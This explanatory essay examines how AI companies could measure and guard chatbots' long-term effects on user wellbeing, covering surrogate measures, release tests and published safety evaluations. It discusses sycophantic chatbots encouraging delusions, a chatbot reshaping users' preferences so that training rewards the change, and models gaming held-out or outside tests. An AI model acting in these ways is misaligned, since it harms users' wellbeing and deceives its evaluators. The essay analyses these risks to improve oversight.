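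Medicine has a famous case of a surrogate failing. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to keep taking one of two drugs or to take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also affected the heart in other ways.

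Using several early signals makes it less likely that an important effect goes unnoticed. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine them into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome that past data would predict from all the signals together. Suppose data from earlier users give this formula:

satisfaction in a year = 4 + 0.3 × mood + 0.2 × evenings with friends per week

If an update raises users' mood by 0.2 points but they lose 0.4 evenings a week, the mood gain adds 0.06 to the index and the lost evenings subtract 0.08, so the index falls by 0.02. Judged on mood alone, the update would have looked beneficial. In a Californian job-training experiment, the method could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of data.

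The index works only if the early signals together capture the whole effect and the formula still holds for the new version. Training a chatbot to raise the index could make both assumptions false. The chatbot might learn to improve mood in ways that no earlier product did, such as taking over users' difficult decisions, and we couldn't tell from the old data how that would affect them a year later.

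Early results can even be the opposite of later ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality checks from some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Both results concern only use, which is much easier to track than wellbeing.

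### The case for a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that users can choose and that is built and tested for long-term wellbeing. They concede that training on immediate preferences works well for tasks such as coding or summarising, where users can judge the result at once.

People increasingly ask chatbots about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer they want often differs from the answer that would help them. For example, someone who keeps asking why a date hasn't replied may like to hear that the other person is probably busy. That answer may be fine once, but hearing it for weeks can keep them from looking honestly at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this repetition.

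Anderson and colleagues argue that current training favours answers that please users. The GPT-4o episode and the research on sycophancy support this well. The paper also cites press accounts of chatbots encouraging users' delusions for days or weeks. These accounts show that severe cases happen, but not how common they are.

They also argue that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things, so a chatbot that gives personal advice should be able to do the same. The comparison has limits, since a therapist has training, meets the client regularly and can lose a licence. Finally, they argue that menus and warnings won't be enough if the underlying model still tends to give answers that win users' approval. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, because the company tried new instructions first and still withdrew the update.

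In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Volunteers would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. The company would first use their answers for evaluation, and would use them for training only where researchers had validated them.

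The argument against training on approval is more convincing than the account of how to train on something better. A coach rewarded for challenging people could learn to raise token objections, and so could a chatbot trained against sycophancy. Because users would choose whether to use the coach mode, a fair evaluation would have to offer it to a random half of them and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't.

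### Objections to the proposal

One practical objection is that long-term outcomes are noisy and that collecting them could become a form of surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and want to collect as little data as possible, only from volunteers. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which may shape people's lives without anyone checking how.

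Critics also worry that such a mode would be paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see its aims and be able to leave it. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because labels and default settings also steer people. They want outsiders to audit both. Denton and colleagues add that ideas of wellbeing differ between cultures, so developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

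Choice is a weaker safeguard if the system can change what people want. Suppose a woman would rate evenings with friends 8 and evenings with the chatbot 4, but after a year of gentle encouragement from the chatbot she would rate them 5 and 9. She would see her friends and report an 8 if the chatbot left her preferences alone, but stay in and report a 9 if it changed them, so training on her answers rewards the change. Judging her life only by her original preferences would avoid this, but would also penalise a chatbot for helping someone learn to enjoy exercise. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of handling changing preferences and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. Letting people switch modes doesn't solve this, because a chatbot that can change how someone wants to spend her evenings might also change which mode she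 wants.

The most fundamental objection is that nobody can optimise another person's flourishing from outside. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* takes its title from John Stuart Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces, not a machine built to a model. On this view, which the essay also finds in Aristotle, making one's own choices is part of flourishing. If a system made all the right choices for someone, their life might be pleasant, but it wouldn't be their own. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people value, because it reflects who they have been and may already have been shaped by earlier optimisation.

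Anderson and colleagues don't address this argument directly, but their collaborator and coach are meant to leave decisions with the user. That is close to what the Cosmos Institute wants, since in its essay it accepts tools that help people deliberate but objects to tools that deliberate for them. The objection therefore applies mainly to maximising a wellbeing score. It is much weaker against measuring harm, because a chatbot can make someone lose sleep or friends even if it can't flourish on their behalf.

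## Choosing measures for monitoring, release tests and training

The chatbot company could use any of the five measures to monitor its users, choose between versions or train the system. A measure that works for one purpose can be useless or dangerous for another.

| Measure | What it captures | Delay | Cost | Ease of manipulation by the system | Monitoring | Release tests | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
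| Public-post sentiment | Mood that people express in public | Days | Low, with access to posts | Medium | Large swings only | No | No |
| Chat-log classifiers | Tone of users' messages; the chatbot's behaviour | Hours | Low | High | Yes, for specific harms | Yes, for the chatbot's behaviour | Only against specific bad behaviour |
| Experience sampling | Feelings during the day | Days to weeks | Medium | Low if prompts are random, otherwise high | Yes | Yes, with a slower measure | No |
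| Life-satisfaction surveys | People's judgement of their lives | Months | High for small effects | Low at first, higher over years | Yes | Yes, as a limit | No |
| Passive sensing | Sleep, movement, some signs of depression | Days | Low in money, high in privacy | High | Volunteers only, alongside surveys | No | No |

Public posts would show little of a chatbot update's effect on wellbeing, because most of the people who write them don't use the chatbot, and those who do may let it draft their posts.

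Chat logs can reveal a rare harm within hours because they cover every conversation. But the chatbot influences how users write, so its own behaviour is a better basis than users' tone for choosing which version to release. Training against a classifier for flattery may be worth the risk, because people can check the classifier's labels against test transcripts.

Asking people at random moments how they feel gives the best picture of their feelings, but someone can have pleasant days while growing dependent on a product, so a release test also needs a measure that tracks slower changes. Life-satisfaction answers are too noisy to use as a reward for single replies, and a system trained on them could raise scores by teaching people to expect less. A large trial can still use them to rule out a serious fall in life satisfaction.

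Passive sensing can favour the wrong version of an assistant because assistants change how people use their phones. EU law also restricts some uses of passive sensing at work.

The conclusions about training could change with more evidence. Kuaishou trained its recommendation system on users' answers to satisfaction questions, and satisfaction rose. The case for such training would be stronger if measures the company had kept out of training also improved over several rounds.

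### How an average can hide serious harm

Suppose that after an update, 1% of users lower their life rating from 7 to 4, and one in 20 of the rest raise theirs by a point. The average rises by about 0.02 points (0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 3). But if the company has 300 million users, three million of them are now much worse off.

The company could see this in the share of people who answer 4 or lower, which the OECD recommends reporting. If 10% of users gave such answers before the update, including 4% who answered exactly 4, the share would rise to about 10.8%. The company would need about 23,000 answers per version to detect that, compared with about 170,000 for the rise in the average. But if the same people had fallen from 4 to 1, the share wouldn't have changed, so the company should also compare the versions at each lower score.

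Surveys usually include too few affected people to measure the rarest harms. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% have conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A survey of 5,000 users would include about seven or eight people from the first group and three or four from the second. A classifier run on all the logs could find far more of them, although OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect. Many of these people were probably in crisis before they turned to the chatbot, so the company should compare the share of users with such conversations between groups randomly assigned to different versions.

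Averages can also hide harm to one city or one age group, as Stray (2020) points out in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*. But a company that checks 40 groups should expect one to look significantly worse by chance, so it should repeat the trial in that group before drawing conclusions.

### Six safeguards and how they fail

Random assignment keeps the company from attributing to an update differences that already existed between people who would choose it and people who wouldn't. Random assignment doesn't help when the chatbot changes the standard by which people rate themselves, or when it affects users' friends in the other group.

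The company can also hold a measure out of training, for example a loneliness questionnaire that a separate team runs and the training team never sees. This makes it harder to tune the system to that measure. OpenAI does something similar when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data.

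A held-out measure becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it to decide what to release. Suppose a version that makes people lonelier has a 5% chance of passing the loneliness check by luck, and after each failure the team submits another version that is just as harmful. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. Although nobody trained on the questionnaire, the repeated decisions selected for a good score on it. If every pass had to be confirmed on new users, the chance would drop to about 5%. A second trial won't expose a version that passes because it changes how people answer, so the company should also replace the questionnaire from time to time.

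Surveying people who have stopped using the product prevents a version from looking good because it drove unhappy users away. But people who left in disgust may ignore the company's emails. The company can offer payment for responding, and can calculate how lonely the people who didn't respond would have to be to reverse the result. If they would only have to be slightly lonelier than those who did, the company shouldn't rely on the result.

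If an update does nothing and is tested on ten unrelated measures, there is a 22% chance that at least one measure shows a statistically significant improvement. A decision rule fixed in advance stops a product team from picking that measure afterwards. But managers can overrule the rule, or write it so loosely that almost any result passes.

Another safeguard is to treat wellbeing as a limit. A version must not make users lonelier by more than a set amount, but it gets no credit for making them less lonely, so pushing the score higher brings little gain. In the earlier example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the score left out content diversity and community wellbeing. A minimum of 5 for each would have stopped the system with all four attributes at 5, the best total possible. The designers would have had to measure the two omitted attributes, but only well enough to know when they reached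 the minimum.

A limit on each release can fail because small losses add up. If the company releases 20 versions a year, each 0.02 SD worse than the last, every version could pass a limit of 0.03 SD while users ended the year 0.4 SD worse off. To prevent this, the company can keep some users on an old version and compare each new version with it. The team also has a reason to nudge the score when a version is close to the limit, as it would with a target.

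An independent body can stop the company from choosing flattering questions or hiding bad results. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as roleplay about suicide. Transluce relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access to their systems, and on the first two for information about real conversations. A company that disliked the results could refuse to help next time. Developers can also train their models to do well on an outside test once they know what it contains.

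### A release decision

Here are invented results for a new version of the chatbot. The company randomly assigned users to the current or the new version, followed them for three months, and got answers from 20,000 people in each group, including people who had quit.

| Measure | New version minus current version (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mood just after use | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
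| Life satisfaction after three months | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Loneliness after three months (higher is worse) | +0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

Before the trial, the company wrote down that it would release the new version only if the intervals ruled out both a fall in life satisfaction of 0.03 SD or more and a rise in loneliness of 0.03 SD or more. Mood just after use wouldn't count. The intervals rule out that fall in life satisfaction but not that rise in loneliness, so the company doesn't release the new version.

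If the company had instead averaged the three results, counting loneliness as a loss, the average would have been about +0.02 SD and it would have released the update. The large gain in mood would have offset the increase in loneliness, even though that gain may last only an hour and people's views of their lives have not improved.

The company should next look at who became lonelier, in case a few users account for most of the rise. If the new version often ends a conversation by inviting the user to talk again that evening, the team could remove the invitation and run another trial on new users.

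The rule would have blocked the update even if life satisfaction had risen by 0.05 SD, and a product manager might object that this is too strict. That case would be harder, since users might reasonably accept a little more loneliness in return for a better life overall. The company can allow such trades, but before it sees the results, it should decide how much added loneliness a given rise in life satisfaction would justify.

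The pattern in this example is realistic. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants, loneliness changed but emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't change detectably. Two weeks after the trial ended, people who had given up AI for 14 days felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, by 0.18 SD each, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the trial. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts. A two-week release test on new users could therefore miss effects that appear later or are larger among long-term users.

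### IEEE 7010 and Stray's proposal

Companies have had a formal procedure for this kind of assessment since 2020, when the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published its *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7010). The standard sets out a "Well-Being Impact Assessment" and collects existing measures from sources such as the OECD and the World Values Survey, so a company doesn't have to invent its own. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in their paper *IEEE 7010*, call it one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI.

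According to Stray, the standard in effect recommends comparing users with non-users before and after a change to the system. Suppose users' life satisfaction rises from 6.4 to 6.5 after an update, while non-users' rises from 6.2 to 6.4. Users gained 0.1 points and non-users gained 0.2, so the estimated effect of the update is −0.1 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which random assignment makes much more plausible. But the method can still be useful once all users have the update and random assignment is no longer possible.

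In 2020 Stray found no published example of anyone making this comparison. IEEE still lists the standard as active in 2026, but the working group behind it has no active projects.

Stray's own proposal gives the measure a larger role. The company first identifies the community that its system affects, which may include people who don't use it, such as residents of a quiet street to which a navigation app diverts traffic. The company and the community then choose a measure together. The company uses it to evaluate the product team and, where possible, builds it into the algorithm's objective. Finally, the company checks what happened to people and revises the measure. It publishes its work throughout.

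In one of Stray's examples of community participation, researchers asked donors, drivers and charities in a food-delivery network to weigh factors such as driving time and neighbourhood poverty. They built a model of each group's priorities, and an algorithm used a voting rule to combine the models' rankings and decide where each donation should go. Nobody is known to have done this for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

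Facebook came closer to the later steps. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg cited research that stronger relationships improve wellbeing, and gave product teams the goal of increasing "meaningful social interactions". Facebook surveyed thousands of people about what they found meaningful, and trained a model to predict which posts would get friends interacting. The company estimated that related changes to video recommendations cut time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. So a large company was willing to accept less use of its product, at least for a while. But Facebook published no evidence on whether its users' wellbeing improved. By the end, the algorithm was optimizing for predicted interactions, as a proxy for relationships, which were themselves a proxy for wellbeing.

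Stray is right that a measure has little effect if nobody's decisions depend on it, but building it into the algorithm's objective is much riskier. Stray recognises that people game targets and recommends changing the measures continually. This works only if someone notices a fault in a measure in time, which requires a second measure outside the objective. Stray worked at the Partnership on AI, whose funders include Facebook and Google, though neither paid for the article.

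### What AI companies check before release

OpenAI's system cards describe how it tested a model for safety. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on AI, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for new models. A year later, the cards for its latest models, including the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list a test called MentalHealthBench and a set of conversations with simulated users.

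OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, shows how such tests affect a release. The simulated users steer long conversations towards self-harm, delusions or dependence, and the score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. On self-harm, the score fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of replies that broke policy tripled. OpenAI still released the model, explaining that undesirable responses hadn't increased in online experiments, and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

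The decision may have been reasonable. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use, and a version from May had scored only 85.2%. Evidence from real conversations arguably deserves more weight. But in its explanation, OpenAI mentions no threshold set in advance for either kind of evidence, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

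Anthropic has published broader studies of people who already use its models. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations to estimate how often AI undermines users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Such a study can detect a harm that a mood score would miss, because people may feel content while handing their decisions to AI. Anthropic's December 2026 survey came closer to measuring how users' lives were going, but it didn't compare randomly assigned model versions.

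OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's log study examine conversations, so they could miss a user who receives only acceptable replies but is losing touch with friends. To detect that, a company could add a loneliness questionnaire to the online experiments it already runs before a release. The main obstacle is time, because OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, so a three-month trial of one version might finish after that version had been replaced. A company could still measure the combined effect of several updates by comparing users on new versions with users kept on an old one, but it couldn't tell which update had caused any harm.
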